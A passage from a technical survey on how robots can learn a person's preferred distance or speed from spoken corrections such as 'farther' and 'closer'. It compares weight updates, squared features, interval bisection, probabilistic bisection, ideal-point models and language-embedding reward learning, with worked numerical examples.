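At that moment the feature falls only from 1 to 0.99, because it is nearly flat around its peak. QuickLAP caps the language model's proposed change to the weight at five times the change in the feature, or 0.05 here. If the weight on speed was 5, as in the simulations by Abi Nader and colleagues, it is still at least 4.95, and the car goes back to 50. Raising the weight would only hold the car to 50 more firmly.

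If the driver kept braking in the same way, the weight would need at least 100 corrections to reach zero, where the feature would no longer affect the car's choice of speed. If the weight fell below zero, the speed farthest from 50 km/h would score best. For a car that can do 130 km/h, that is 130, where the feature is −1.56, compared with 0 at a standstill. Unless the other features prevented it, a long series of requests to slow down would end with the car at top speed.

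A lower weight can slow the car in some places, since the cones and the lane then count for more relative to speed. But no weight makes 40 km/h the best speed on an empty road, because the correction "slower" can only change how much the wrong speed counts.

The same is true of a safe radius. If distance stops counting at 0.9 m, raising the weight won't help a person who wants 1.2 m, because the robot gets no extra reward for the last 30 cm. Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge that QuickLAP relies on predefined features and that these can be hard to specify in many settings.

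### Distance and its square

The target doesn't have to be a fixed number inside the feature. Multiplying out a bowl with its peak at T gives

−(d − T)² = 2T d − d² − T²

The last term is the same for every trajectory, so it never affects which one the robot chooses. The rest is a weighted sum of d and d², and T now appears only in the weight on d. An engineer can therefore give the robot both features and let it learn both weights:

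R = w₁d + w₂d²

The slope of this curve is w₁ + 2w₂d, which is zero at

d = −w₁ / (2w₂)

If w₂ is negative, the curve opens downwards and its peak is the target. With w₁ = 2.4 and w₂ = −1, the target is 2.4/2 = 1.2 m. The reward is 1.08 at 0.6 m, 1.44 at 1.2 m and 0 at 2.4 m.

Apart from a constant, this is the same curve as in the earlier trade-off, where the reward was 1.2d − (d − 0.6)², or 2.4d − d² − 0.36 when multiplied out. The d² term came from the penalty for a detour in one room in that example, but here it is part of the person's preference, so the robot also applies it in the next room.

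Suppose the robot passes at a distance d₀ and the person says "farther". A slightly larger distance would then have a higher reward, so the slope at d₀ must be positive:

w₁ + 2w₂d₀ > 0

The robot has measured d₀, so the only unknowns are the two weights, and the condition is linear in them. If w₂ is negative, dividing by −2w₂ (a positive number) gives

−w₁ / (2w₂) > d₀

The left side is the target. The correction therefore means exactly that the target exceeds the current distance.

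"Farther" at 0.6 m requires w₁ + 1.2w₂ > 0, and "closer" at 2.4 m requires w₁ + 4.8w₂ < 0. The weights w₁ = 2.4 and w₂ = −1 satisfy both, giving 1.2 and −2.4. Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that 3.6w₂ must be negative, so the curve has a peak, and the two conditions place it between 0.6 m and 2.4 m. The same two corrections ruled out every weight on raw distance. The method of Jin and colleagues can use such conditions without modification, since the rewards in their two games already included squares.

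Corrections from only one side do not determine the sign of w₂. After a single "farther" at 0.6 m, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 fit the correction. The reward is then d², and the robot passes at 3.0 m. When w₂ is positive, −w₁/(2w₂) is the distance with the lowest reward instead of the highest. With w₁ = −2.4 and w₂ = 1, the robot would pass as far from 1.2 m as it could, which is again at 3.0 m.

The additive update runs into this problem immediately. If both weights start at zero and the learning rate is 1, a push from 0.6 m to 0.8 m adds 0.2 to w₁ and 0.28 to w₂. Both weights are now positive, so the robot next passes at 3.0 m. When the person pushes it back to 2.5 m, the weights become −0.3 and −2.47. The reward now peaks at −0.06 m, so the robot passes at 0.3 m, the near end of its range. Adding the square lets the reward represent the target, but the additive update still sends the robot from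 one end of its range to the other, as it did with one weight.

An engineer can prevent the valley by requiring w₂ to be negative. The reward can still represent people who always want more distance. For example, with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = −1, the target is 5 m and the reward rises throughout the robot's range. A stricter option is to fix w₂ at −1. The target is then w₁/2, so learning w₁ is equivalent to learning the target.

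The drawback of fixing w₂ is that it also fixes how strongly distance counts relative to everything else. Doubling both weights leaves the target at 1.2 m but makes the robot accept a longer detour to get near it. A directional correction that involves only distance restricts the ratio of the two weights but not their size. The robot has to learn the size from situations in which the person gives up some comfort for a shorter path, or accepts a longer path for more comfort.

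### Selecting polynomial features

A robot with several raw features may need the square of each one. It may also need their products, because the target for one feature can depend on another. If the reward includes a term w₃dv, where v is the robot's speed, the target distance becomes −(w₁ + w₃v)/(2w₂). With the weights above and w₃ = 0.5, the person wants the robot 1.2 m away when it is barely moving and 1.45 m away when it moves at 1 m/s.

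Adding every square and pairwise product turns six raw features into 27, and ten into 65. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) proposed a way to start with all of them and keep only the useful ones. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour.

They chose second-degree polynomials so that the robot would match the variances and covariances of the demonstrated features as well as their averages. This kind of learning adjusts the weights until the robot's average feature values match those in the demonstrations. If speed is the only feature, the robot matches the demonstrator's average speed, but its speed may vary far more than the demonstrator's did. If squared speed is also a feature, the robot matches the variance too, because variance is the average of the square minus the square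 of the average. Including products of features does the same for covariances.

To select features, Baimukashev and colleagues first estimate how probable each demonstrated trajectory is, based on how often the demonstrations visit similar states. In their model, the logarithm of that probability rises in proportion to the reward. They therefore use an F-statistic to test how well each candidate feature alone predicts the logarithm, and keep the highest-scoring features.

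The experiments tested this on three simulated control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-link arm above a certain height. The table shows the average score on each task, where higher is better. The last row is for a controller trained on the task's true reward.

| Features in the reward | Pendulum | Pole on cart | Two-link arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw states only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
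| Chosen by hand | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All raw states, squares and products | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected automatically | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| True reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

The raw states did badly everywhere. This is easy to explain for the pole, because it has to stay upright and the cart has to stay near the centre, and both targets are in the middle of a range. But the full set of squares and products also did poorly on the pole, and Baimukashev and colleagues suspect noise or accidental correlations. So having the right feature available is not enough if many irrelevant ones come with it.

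The experiments used 100 to 200 demonstrations per task from trained controllers, and no corrections from people. Their targets were also convenient, since zero meant upright or centred. If the selection keeps d² but drops d, w₁ is lost and the target is fixed at zero. This does no harm for targets like those, but a target distance of zero would send the mug straight towards the person. For distances and speeds, a selection method should keep or drop d and d² together.

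Baimukashev and colleagues expect that different experts could share one set of features and differ only in their weights, though they did not test this. Target preferences fit that description well. One person's weights might be 2.4 and −1, which gives a target of 1.2 m, while another's might be 1.6 and −1, which gives a target of 0.8 m.

### Whether words can change a feature's shape

In all of these methods, an engineer decides which features will have squared terms or built-in targets before the robot interacts with anyone. It would be more flexible to add them in response to a person's correction. Language models can already write the code for a feature, so a person's words might be enough to replace a raw distance with a bowl-shaped function centered on a target distance.

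*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), from researchers at MIT and New York University, comes closest to this. The paper introduces FLEX, a system that edits a robot's list of features in response to typed corrections. The reward is linear. Language determines which features are in it, and demonstrations determine their weights. After each correction, FLEX uses GPT-4o for three operations in a fixed order:

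- ADD asks whether the current features can explain the correction. If not, the language model names a new feature and writes a Python function to compute it.
- GENERALIZE works out the intent behind the correction and widens existing features to match. Distance from a laptop might become distance from any electronic device.
- MASK goes through the features one at a time and removes those that are irrelevant to the task.

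The researchers first tested FLEX on a small grid in which a robot had to avoid hot appliances or dangerous terrain. They built seven scenarios that called for different combinations of the three operations and scored the results from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 in every scenario. A method that can only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that starts with a long list and can only remove features scored as low as 0.43. Asking the language model for a whole new list in one step gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99.

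They then tested sequences of five corrections on a simulated arm carrying coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. In the coffee sequence, the user first asks the arm to go near a bowl, later tells it to ignore the bowl, and finally says that an earlier warning about a laptop also applies to a phone. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. Twelve people who tried the system rated it significantly above the add-only method for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended changes. As in the QuickLAP studies, the researchers had chosen the preferences in advance, so no participant taught the arm a distance they had chosen themselves.

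This is good evidence that language can fix a list of features, but none of the three operations is meant to change how a feature's value depends on distance, as would be needed to turn a distance feature into a bowl centered on a target distance. Suppose the arm already has a feature for distance from the laptop, and the person says "farther from the laptop". The instructions for ADD tell the language model to answer "NO NEW FEATURE" if the existing features cover the objects and relationships in the correction, as they do here. GENERALIZE changes which objects the feature applies to. The language model writes new code for this, but it is instructed only to use a broader property such as "electronic". MASK can only keep the feature or remove it.

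The researchers list a related limitation. When a user says "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX doesn't use what the words imply about the weight. But changing the weight might not help either. The language model's example code for distance features counts only how far the arm comes inside a margin of 0.4 m. If the model copies this pattern, the feature is zero everywhere beyond the margin, so increasing the weight won't move an arm that already passes at 0.45 m farther away. That requires a wider margin, which changes the feature's shape.

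A fourth operation could make that change. The language model would receive an existing feature and the correction, and return a new function of the same distance. If the person said "keep it about a metre away", the function could be a bowl centred on 1 m. "Farther" contains no number, so the model would have to guess the target or add d² and let the weights set the target. The second option is safer because it doesn't depend on the model's idea of what most people like. FLEX warns that the model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

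People can also reshape a feature without language. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) show a person two robot states and ask which one better respects a single feature, such as the robot's distance from a laptop. The person can also call the two equal. A small neural network uses the answers to learn a new curve for the feature. The curve can vary with context, such as how full a cup is. The new feature then replaces the raw one in a linear reward.

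Twelve participants taught a simulated arm how far to keep a utensil from a person, depending on how sharp it was, and from a stove, depending on how hot the stove was. They answered 100 questions for each feature. They rated the reshaped features above the raw ones after 25 questions, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100. For the distance from a person, six participants wanted roughly the same thing and the other six described five different variations, so a single curve chosen by a designer would have been wrong for many of them.

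The method could in principle learn a target, since a person who prefers 1.2 m would choose it over both 0.6 m and 2.4 m. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues did not test this in simulation, where all seven true curves either only rise or only fall with the raw feature. They also capped the raw distance from a person at 1 m, so 1.2 m and 2.4 m have the same value. The network could distinguish them only by using the positions of the arm and the person, which it also receives.

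## Treating a correction as a bound on the target

A robot can learn the target itself, instead of weights, by treating each correction as a bound on it. "Farther" at 0.6 m and "closer" at 2.4 m cancelled out as changes of weight, but as bounds they place the target between 0.6 m and 2.4 m. Weights on distance and its square lead to the same bounds, but a robot that searches for the target directly never has to consider a reward that is lowest at a middle distance.

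### Halving the interval

Suppose the person's target is still 1.2 m, and the robot with the mug can pass at any distance up to 3.0 m. It happens to pass at 0.6 m and then at 2.4 m, and after that it always tries the middle of the remaining interval.

| Closest distance | Correction | Target lies between | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | "farther" | 0.6 m and 3.0 m | 2.4 m |
| 2.4 m | "closer" | 0.6 m and 2.4 m | 1.8 m |
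| 1.5 m | "closer" | 0.6 m and 1.5 m | 0.9 m |
| 1.05 m | "farther" | 1.05 m and 1.5 m | 0.45 m |
| 1.275 m | "closer" | 1.05 m and 1.275 m | 0.225 m |

The next midpoint is 1.16 m, 4 cm from the target. Each further correction at a midpoint halves the interval, so ten times the precision takes only three or four more corrections.

The bounds also apply in the room where the direct path passes 2.0 m from the person. A weight of 1.2 on raw distance made the robot pass at 2.6 m there, but a robot that has learned the interval would aim for 1.16 m. It would still need a weight to decide how long a detour is worth making, because the interval doesn't measure how much the person minds when the robot misses the target distance.

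Halving can be unpleasant for the person. After the first "farther" at 0.6 m, the midpoint is 1.8 m, which is as far from the target as the pass they just corrected.

### When an answer is wrong

Strict halving cannot recover from a mistake. Suppose the person says "farther" at 1.5 m by accident. The interval becomes 1.5 m to 2.4 m, which excludes the target. The person then says "closer" at 1.95 m, 1.725 m and every later distance, and the robot settles at 1.5 m, 30 cm too far away.

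*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) describes the simple remedy of repeating each question and taking the majority answer. If the person is right 80% of the time, a search with five questions gets five right answers only 33% of the time. Asking each question three times raises the share of searches with no wrong majority to 58%, because each majority is right 90% of the time, but the person has to give 15 answers instead of five.

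Buyukkalayci, Karakas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Binary Search via Overlapping Partitions*, let the two halves overlap instead. With an overlap of 10 cm on each side, a mistaken "farther" at 1.25 m would rule out only distances below 1.15 m, so the target of 1.2 m would remain in the search. A wider overlap makes it less likely that the target is excluded, but it lengthens the search. The overlap helps with mistakes close to the target, where people find it hardest to judge, but a careless "farther" at 1.5 m would still exclude 1.2 m.

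Probabilistic bisection, which Michael Horstein proposed in 1963, never rules out any value completely. In the communication problem Horstein was working on, as *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes it, a sender wants to convey a number over a line that sometimes corrupts a bit, but the sender can see which bits arrived. The receiver keeps a probability distribution over the number, and the sender keeps reporting whether the number is above or below that distribution's median. In the mug example, the person is the sender and the robot is the receiver. The person can see the robot's current guess because the robot acts on it.

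Suppose the robot starts out considering every distance from 0.3 m to 3.0 m equally likely, and assumes that 80% of corrections are right. It passes at 0.6 m and hears "farther". *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) gives the Bayesian update for a trial at any point in the range, which works out as follows:

- Before the correction, the probability that the target is above 0.6 m is 2.4/2.7 = 0.889, and the probability that it is below is 0.111.
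- If the target is above, the person says "farther" with probability 0.8. If it is below, the person says so by mistake with probability 0.2. The total probability of hearing "farther" is 0.8 × 0.889 + 0.2 × 0.111 = 0.733.
- The new probability that the target is above 0.6 m is 0.8 × 0.889 / 0.733 = 0.970.

The robot learned little because it already gave "farther" a high probability at 0.6 m. A pass at the median, 1.65 m, would have taught it more, since either word would have raised the probability that the target lay on the indicated side from 50% to 80%. Horstein's method therefore always tries the median. At the median, the robot multiplies the probability density on the side the person indicated by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the density on the other side by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4.

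The next table shows a search that begins with a mistake. The robot starts again from the uniform belief, and the person, who wants 1.2 m, accidentally says "farther" at 1.65 m.

| Closest distance | Correction | Probability that the target is below 1.65 m | Next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 m | "farther" (wrong) | 20% | 2.16 m |
| 2.16 m | "closer" | 32% | 1.84 m |
| 1.84 m | "closer" | 51% | 1.62 m |
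| 1.62 m | "closer" | 80% | 1.12 m |

Two correct answers bring the robot back to where it was before the mistake, and a third takes it close to the target. With strict halving, the robot would have stayed above 1.65 m forever.

This method also handles conflicting corrections better than the Gaussian belief about a weight. With that belief, conflicting corrections made the robot more confident that distance did not matter. With this method, if the person says "farther" and then "closer" at the same distance, the robot's belief returns to what it was before both corrections. If the person says "farther" at 0.6 m and "closer" at 2.4 m, the belief concentrates between those distances.

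Later work showed that the method is optimal for reducing the entropy of the belief, a measure of its total uncertainty, and that the expected error shrinks exponentially with the number of answers. Both results assume that every answer is equally reliable. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, point out that this assumption fails near the target. Someone who wants 1.2 m can easily tell that 0.6 m is too close, but their answer at 1.19 m is almost random.

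Their solution is to repeat the question at one point until the answers clearly favour one side. The searcher counts +1 for each "farther" and −1 for each "closer", and stops after m answers if the total is at least

√(2m (ln(m + 1) − ln γ))

in either direction. The verdict is then right with probability at least 1 − γ/2. For a reliability of 80%, γ is 0.4, and the formula requires six answers at the same distance even if all six agree. Nobody would put up with that from a robot carrying coffee. Frazier and colleagues also show that the error, measured against the total number of answers, falls only a little more slowly than one over its square root, so halving the error takes roughly four times as many answers.

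This matters less for a robot than it seems to, because people stop correcting the robot when it is close enough, so the search usually ends before their answers become no better than chance.

### Narrowing down images

*WhittleSearch* (Kovashka, Parikh and Grauman, 2015) applied the same idea to image search, with many features at once. A shopper looking at a photo of a shoe might ask for something "more formal" or "less shiny". Each phrase favours images with more, or less, of that feature than the reference photo. In one of the paper's searches, a user commented first on a very high heel and then on a lower one, which bounded the target heel height from both sides.

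The system often makes mistakes when it estimates how shiny or formal a shoe is. Kovashka and colleagues trained a ranking function for each attribute on people's judgements of pairs of images. These functions put 23% of test pairs in the wrong order for shoes, 30% for faces and 33% for outdoor scenes. The system therefore calculates the probability that an image satisfies each phrase and multiplies that image's probabilities together, so an image that seems to violate one phrase drops in the ranking but can rise again. A version that deleted such images removed the one the user wanted in about 93% of searches.

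In a second version, the system chooses the reference images itself. For each attribute, it sorts all the images into a binary tree with the median image, called the pivot, at the top. If the user wants something shinier than the pivot, the next pivot for shininess is the median of the shinier half. An answer of "equally" ends the search on that attribute. With ten attributes there are up to ten pivots to choose from, and the system asks about the one with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.

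To test this, the researchers picked 200 target images at random and simulated the answers. The table shows the average number of questions before the target ranked in the top 40, about one page of results. In the alternative method, each question is about the current top-ranked image and a random attribute.

| Collection | Pivot images | Highest-ranked image |
|---|---|---|
| 14,658 shoes | 12 | 21 |
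| 2,688 outdoor scenes | 10 | 21 |
| 772 faces | 4 | 9 |

When the robot halves an interval for one feature, the midpoint is both its best guess and its most informative trial. With ten attributes, testing the best guess often yields little information. A robot that learns several targets at once must likewise choose between acting on its best guess and trying something more informative.

The pivots also helped with real people. Paid online workers answered five questions from each method in up to 50 searches per collection. For a set of 1,000 shoes, the pivot version needed 1.9 questions on average to find a shoe that other workers judged very similar to the target, compared with 3.15 for the alternative.

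Another test compared the two versions of WhittleSearch on 20 shoe searches, with five workers for each. When people chose their own comments, they took longer than when they answered the system's questions, but they were more confident and the target ended up slightly higher in the ranking. People usually choose which corrections to give a robot, so the corrections are likely to be reliable, but they may also concern obvious errors that the robot could have predicted.

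The workers were looking for an image that the researchers had shown them, so the experiments don't show how well people can describe their own tastes in this way. A robot can measure its distance from a person much more accurately than image-search software can measure how formal a shoe is, so most of the robot's errors would come from the person's answers.

### Ideal points and hyperplanes

In the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950, a person prefers options closer to their ideal point. Suppose passes at 0.6, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.4 m are marked on a strip of paper, and the strip is folded at the person's ideal point, 1.2 m. Reading outwards from the fold gives the person's order of preference, which is 1.0, 1.5, 0.6, 2.4. Coombs's method, called unfolding, infers the positions of the options and the ideal points from people's rankings.

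The evidence in this model is usually a choice between two options. Suppose the person's ideal point is x and the options are p and q, where each is a list of feature values. The person prefers p if it is nearer to x:

‖x − p‖² < ‖x − q‖²

Multiplying out both sides gives a term ‖x‖² on each, which cancels. What remains is

2(p − q) · x > ‖p‖² − ‖q‖²

The left side is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x and the right side is a known number, so the boundary between the two possible answers is flat. It is a point if there is one feature, a line if there are two, and a hyperplane if there are more. The boundary runs halfway between p and q, and the answer places x on one side of it.

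If only distance matters, someone who prefers a pass at 1.0 m to one at 1.8 m has a target below the midpoint, 1.4 m. A directional correction is the limiting case of this comparison, in which the two options are very close together. If the person says "farther" at 0.6 m, they would prefer 0.61 m, so their target is above 0.605 m.

If the robot's speed matters too, each comparison restricts a combination of the two targets. Suppose the person prefers a pass at 1.0 m and 0.5 m/s to one at 1.6 m and 0.9 m/s. The inequality then becomes

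1.2 × target distance + 0.8 × target speed < 2.12

A target of 1.2 m and 0.6 m/s satisfies this, but so does a target of 1.6 m and 0.2 m/s. The robot has to combine several comparisons to locate the ideal point.

Massimino and Davenport worked out how many paired comparisons it takes to locate an ideal point. Let n be the number of features, R the radius of the region that might contain the point, and ε the largest acceptable error. If the pairs are drawn at random from a suitable distribution, a number of comparisons proportional to nR/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, is enough to locate any ideal point in the region with high probability. No list of comparisons fixed in advance can do much better, because guaranteeing that accuracy takes at least (2/e) × nR/ε of them, where e is about 2.718.

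If all the paired options are too similar, the hyperplanes pass close to the centre of the region and can't locate points near its edge. If the options are too spread out, many hyperplanes miss the region.

Using earlier answers to choose each batch of pairs greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. Massimino and Davenport centre each new batch on the current estimate and halve the radius each time, so the number of comparisons grows with the logarithm of R/ε instead of R/ε. In the one-dimensional mug example, narrowing the 2.7 m range to 10 cm intervals takes 26 boundaries if the robot has to fix them all in advance, but five if it can halve the remaining range each time.

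They also proved that if an adversary reverses a small share of the answers, the bound on the estimate's error grows in proportion to that share. In simulations with five features and 1,000 comparisons, the adversary reversed the answers whose hyperplanes lay farthest from the ideal point, and the error grew rapidly once more than about 17% of the answers were wrong.

A comparison between two distances reliably shows which side of their midpoint the target is on only if people dislike "too near" and "too far" equally. At the unequal rates that Welsch and colleagues measured for personal space, someone whose target is 1.1 m would have a discomfort of about 41 at 0.8 m and 23 at 1.6 m. They would choose 1.6 m, and the robot would wrongly conclude that the target is above the midpoint, 1.2 m. Directional corrections avoid this error. If the same person says "farther" at 0.8 m and "closer" at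 1.6 m, the robot can correctly conclude that the target is between those distances, however unequal the rates are.

The model also needs a common scale for the features, since plain distance treats an error of 1 m the same as an error of 1 m/s. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, estimate the scale together with the ideal point. They replace the squared distance with (x − p)ᵀM(x − p), where M is a learned matrix. Its diagonal entries determine how much each feature counts, and its off-diagonal entries allow features to interact. With six features, the method has to estimate 21 numbers for M in addition to the six coordinates of the ideal point.

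*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses ideal points to model what different people want from a language model. Each person's ideal point is a mixture of a few shared prototypes, so modeling a new user's preferences requires estimating only a few mixing proportions. But the coordinates come from a neural network's representation of the text and have no names, so a user can't say which should go up or down and has to choose between whole answers.

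### Choosing a pair that people can judge

Showing someone two runs is useful only if they can tell which they prefer. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) that people answer unreliably when two options are almost identical or so different that there is little basis for comparison.

In a common model, the person's certainty depends on the difference between the two options' squared distances from the ideal point. Suppose that point is 1.2 m. For passes at 1.1 m and 1.4 m, the squared distances are 0.01 and 0.04, a difference of 0.03. For passes at 3.0 m and 3.1 m, they are 3.24 and 3.61, a difference of 0.37. The model predicts a much more certain answer for the second pair, although those passes are both far too distant and differ by only 10 cm.

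Nadagouda and colleagues divide the difference by a constant for the noise level and by the square root of the sum of the two distances' fourth powers. With the constant set to 1, the result is 0.73 for 1.1 m against 1.4 m and 0.08 for 3.0 m against 3.1 m, which is much more plausible.

Under this model, the best pair is centred on the current estimate and differs along the direction in which the robot is most uncertain. If there is only one feature, a rough rule is to place the options one standard deviation on either side of the estimate. With an estimate of 1.2 m and a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the robot would show passes at 0.9 m and 1.5 m. The two options in later pairs would be closer together as the uncertainty shrank.

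The researchers tested the method on artificial data, on preferences for summaries of Reddit posts, and on tuning the controller of a simulated wheeled robot. In the robot experiments, it had the lowest path-following error of the three methods they compared. This result supports their way of choosing pairs, but it doesn't show how the method would handle a personal target for distance or speed, because path-following error is an objective measure and lower is always better.

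### Words that carry more than a direction

A directional correction takes one run, while a comparison takes two. Some phrases let the robot learn more from a single run than which side the target is on.

"Too far" implies that the current distance is unacceptable, while someone who says "closer" might only want a small improvement. If the robot knows that the person tolerates misses of up to 10 cm, "too far" at 1.5 m means the target is below 1.4 m. If the same person watches a pass at 1.275 m and says nothing, the target is probably between 1.175 m and 1.375 m, and the robot can stop searching.

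"That is enough" is harder to interpret. Someone who has asked for more distance twice and then says "that is enough" at 1.3 m may have a target near 1.3 m, or may not care about extra distance beyond 0.9 m. The phrase only means that 1.3 m meets their requirement, so it gives an upper limit on the least distance they will accept, which may be well below the distance they like best.

In their live tests, Kovashka and colleagues gave twice as much weight to "a lot more" and "a lot less", treating the stronger phrase as a sign of confidence. They also describe related work that draws inferences from what users leave out. If a user asks for something less shiny than one shoe when the same page shows a duller one, the target is probably not duller than that second shoe, or the user would have chosen it for the comparison. A robot could make the same kind of inference if it displayed several possible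 paths, but not if it showed only one run, because the person would have no alternative to choose for the comparison.

Food companies have long collected such answers with just-about-right scales. A person tastes a drink and rates its sweetness, typically in five steps: much too weak, slightly too weak, just about right, slightly too strong and much too strong. Each answer shows which side of the taster's own target the drink is on and roughly how far away it is. Companies often also ask how much the taster likes the drink overall. They can then subtract the average liking among people who found it too sweet from the average among those who found it just right. The difference indicates how much the excess sweetness matters, which an interval for the target doesn't show.

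Having many tasters rate one product is enough to learn about a population. Suppose 100 people watch a robot pass 1.0 m away, and 55 answer "too close", 30 "just about right" and 15 "too far". More than half have a target above 1.0 m, so the manufacturer should increase the factory setting. The robot would still have to learn each customer's target.

The distance ratings that Welsch and colleagues collected amount to a finer version of this scale. With their average slopes, a rating of −40 at 0.9 m means the robot is about 30 cm too close, which puts the target near 1.2 m after a single answer. A rating of +40 would mean it is about 87 cm too far away. People use such scales differently, so the robot should treat the result as a first guess and keep correcting it.

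A producer who uses the scale assumes that there is a right amount. But people may answer "too little" at every level of something they always want more of, such as the chocolate in a biscuit. The producer would then be wrong to conclude that the target was just above the highest level tested.

### Where bounds break down

Horstein's method works because all possible targets and trials lie on one line. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* extends it to some problems where they can't be ordered this way, but only under a geometric condition on the possible answers and questions. Frazier and colleagues left open whether probabilistic bisection works in more than one dimension. But a robot seldom changes one feature at a time. For example, a wider pass also takes longer, so someone who says "closer" may be happy with the distance and just want the coffee sooner.

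If people name the feature they mean, the robot can keep a separate interval for each feature, much as WhittleSearch keeps a tree for each attribute. This works only if the target for one feature does not depend on the values of the others. Suppose a person's target distance rises from 1.2 m to 1.45 m as the robot speeds up. They will say "closer" to a slow pass at 1.3 m and "farther" to a fast one. Both corrections are accurate, but together they require a target both below and above 1.3 m, so the interval is empty. The robot could keep an interval for each speed or learn how the target changes with speed, but either would need more corrections.

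Targets also change over time. A person may get used to the robot and let it come closer, or want more space when there are guests. If the interval has shrunk to between 1.05 m and 1.275 m and the target then moves to 1.5 m, a robot that only halves the interval will never move beyond 1.275 m, however often the person says "farther".

Massimino and Davenport showed that if the ideal point jitters randomly around a fixed position from one comparison to the next, the error grows roughly in proportion to the size of the jitter, so small shifts do limited harm. But after a lasting change, old answers point to the wrong place. A robot that keeps probabilities can allow for this by spreading a small part of its belief evenly over the whole range before each run, so that recent corrections count for more. The robot would then never become completely certain, and occasional mistaken corrections would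 shift its estimate further.

Another problem arises when someone is frightened of hot coffee and says "farther" every time. Starting at 0.6 m, the robot tries 1.8, 2.4, 2.7 and 2.85 m and gets the same correction at each. The interval now runs from 2.85 m to 3.0 m, which looks like a precise estimate. It even leads to the right behaviour in this room, because the robot can't go farther away than 3.0 m.

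But the upper limit came from the room, not the person. In a hall where it could pass 6 m away, the robot would approach to about 2.9 m and frighten the person again. The robot should therefore record which limits came from corrections and which from its surroundings. For this person, it has learned only that the target, if there is one, is above 2.85 m. Saying "farther" never sets an upper limit, however often the person repeats it, and someone with a target of 4 m could have given the same corrections.

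## Treating a correction as a local comparison and learning the shape

A robot that searches for a target by narrowing an interval assumes that the person's liking rises to a single peak and then falls. Suppose someone likes the robot to pass at 0.6 m, where they can reach the mug, or at 2.4 m, where the robot is out of the way, but dislikes the distances in between. At 1.2 m this person may well say "closer", and a robot that halves the interval would then permanently rule out 2.4 m.

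Under the local reading, "closer" at 1.2 m means only that a somewhat nearer pass would be better. The robot collects such comparisons and fits a reward model to them that can take almost any shape, such as a neural network. If the person says "farther" at 0.6 m and "closer" at 2.4 m, the fitted curve has to rise at the first distance and fall at the second, so it peaks somewhere in between, even though no engineer decided in advance that distance has a target. If the person says "farther" everywhere, the same model can fit a curve that only rises.

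### Phrases and runs in one space

Yang and colleagues built a system that learns a reward from comparative phrases alone. Hirota, Yang and colleagues added a way to choose which run to show the person next (*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, 2025).

The system has two encoders. One turns a trajectory into a vector ϕ, and the other, a pretrained language model called T5, turns a phrase into a vector ψ in the same space. Each training example consists of two runs, A and B, and a phrase for how B differs from A. Training adjusts both encoders to make this loss small:

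−log sigmoid(ψ · (ϕ_B − ϕ_A))

The dot product is large when the phrase's vector points from A towards B. The loss is 0.13 if the dot product is 2, and 2.13 if it is −2. A second term in the loss pulls every phrase vector towards a length of 1 and penalizes trajectory vectors longer than 1.

The researchers simulated 448 runs of a robot arm picking up a cube and 324 of an arm pressing a button. They used hand-made features such as speed and height to decide which phrases fitted each pair of runs, but the trajectory encoder received only camera images, readings from the robot's own sensors and its actions. On runs and phrases held back from training, the phrase vector pointed the right way for 85% of the cube examples and 83% of the button examples.

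The phrases came from short lists that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, expanded to more than 600 sentences per task. The list for the cube task gives five ways to ask for more speed and five ways to ask for less. "Move more moderate", the only phrase in the list that names a middle value, is in the second group with "Move at a lower speed" and "Move slower", so it was treated as another way to say "slower". But someone watching an arm move too slowly would use "more moderate" to ask for more speed.

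### Learning from an imagined run

To learn one person's reward, the system shows them a run and asks for a phrase. It then adds the phrase's vector, ψ, to the run's vector, ϕ. The sum, ϕ + ψ, is the point in the space that represents an improved run, which no robot carries out.

A neural network r gives each point a reward. The probability that the person prefers the imagined run to the real one follows the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired choices:

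P = e^r(ϕ + ψ) / (e^r(ϕ + ψ) + e^r(ϕ))

The probability P is 50% when the two runs have equal rewards and 73% when the imagined run's reward is higher by 1. The explicit loss is the average of −log P over all the person's corrections, so training raises the reward of each imagined run above that of the run the person watched.

The implicit loss uses the person's choice of what to correct. Someone who says "farther from the stove" could have said "slower" or "higher" instead, so the change in distance probably matters more to them. The system samples other phrases, adds each one's vector to the same run, and trains the network to prefer the imagined run the person asked for. In simulation, the two losses together worked better than either alone.

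The imagined run may be a large change, however. Training keeps the trajectory vectors within a ball of radius 1, and a phrase vector is about as long as that radius. In a one-dimensional version where distances from 0.3 m to 3.0 m fill the range from −1 to 1, a step of length 1 covers 1.35 m. "Farther" at 0.6 m then becomes a preference for 1.95 m over 0.6 m. Someone who wants 1.2 m and minds being too close as much as being too far would choose 0.6 m, so the system would learn a false comparison even though the correction was true. In the real, higher-dimensional space, the same step might cover less distance, but training doesn't make it small. Training also pulls the vectors for "a little farther" and "much farther" towards the same length.

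### Loops without memory

The shared space also lets a robot respond to a phrase without learning a reward. Given the current run ϕ₀, the robot searches a fixed set of runs for the ϕ′ with the highest value of

ψ · (ϕ′ − ϕ₀) / (‖ϕ′‖ ‖ϕ₀‖)

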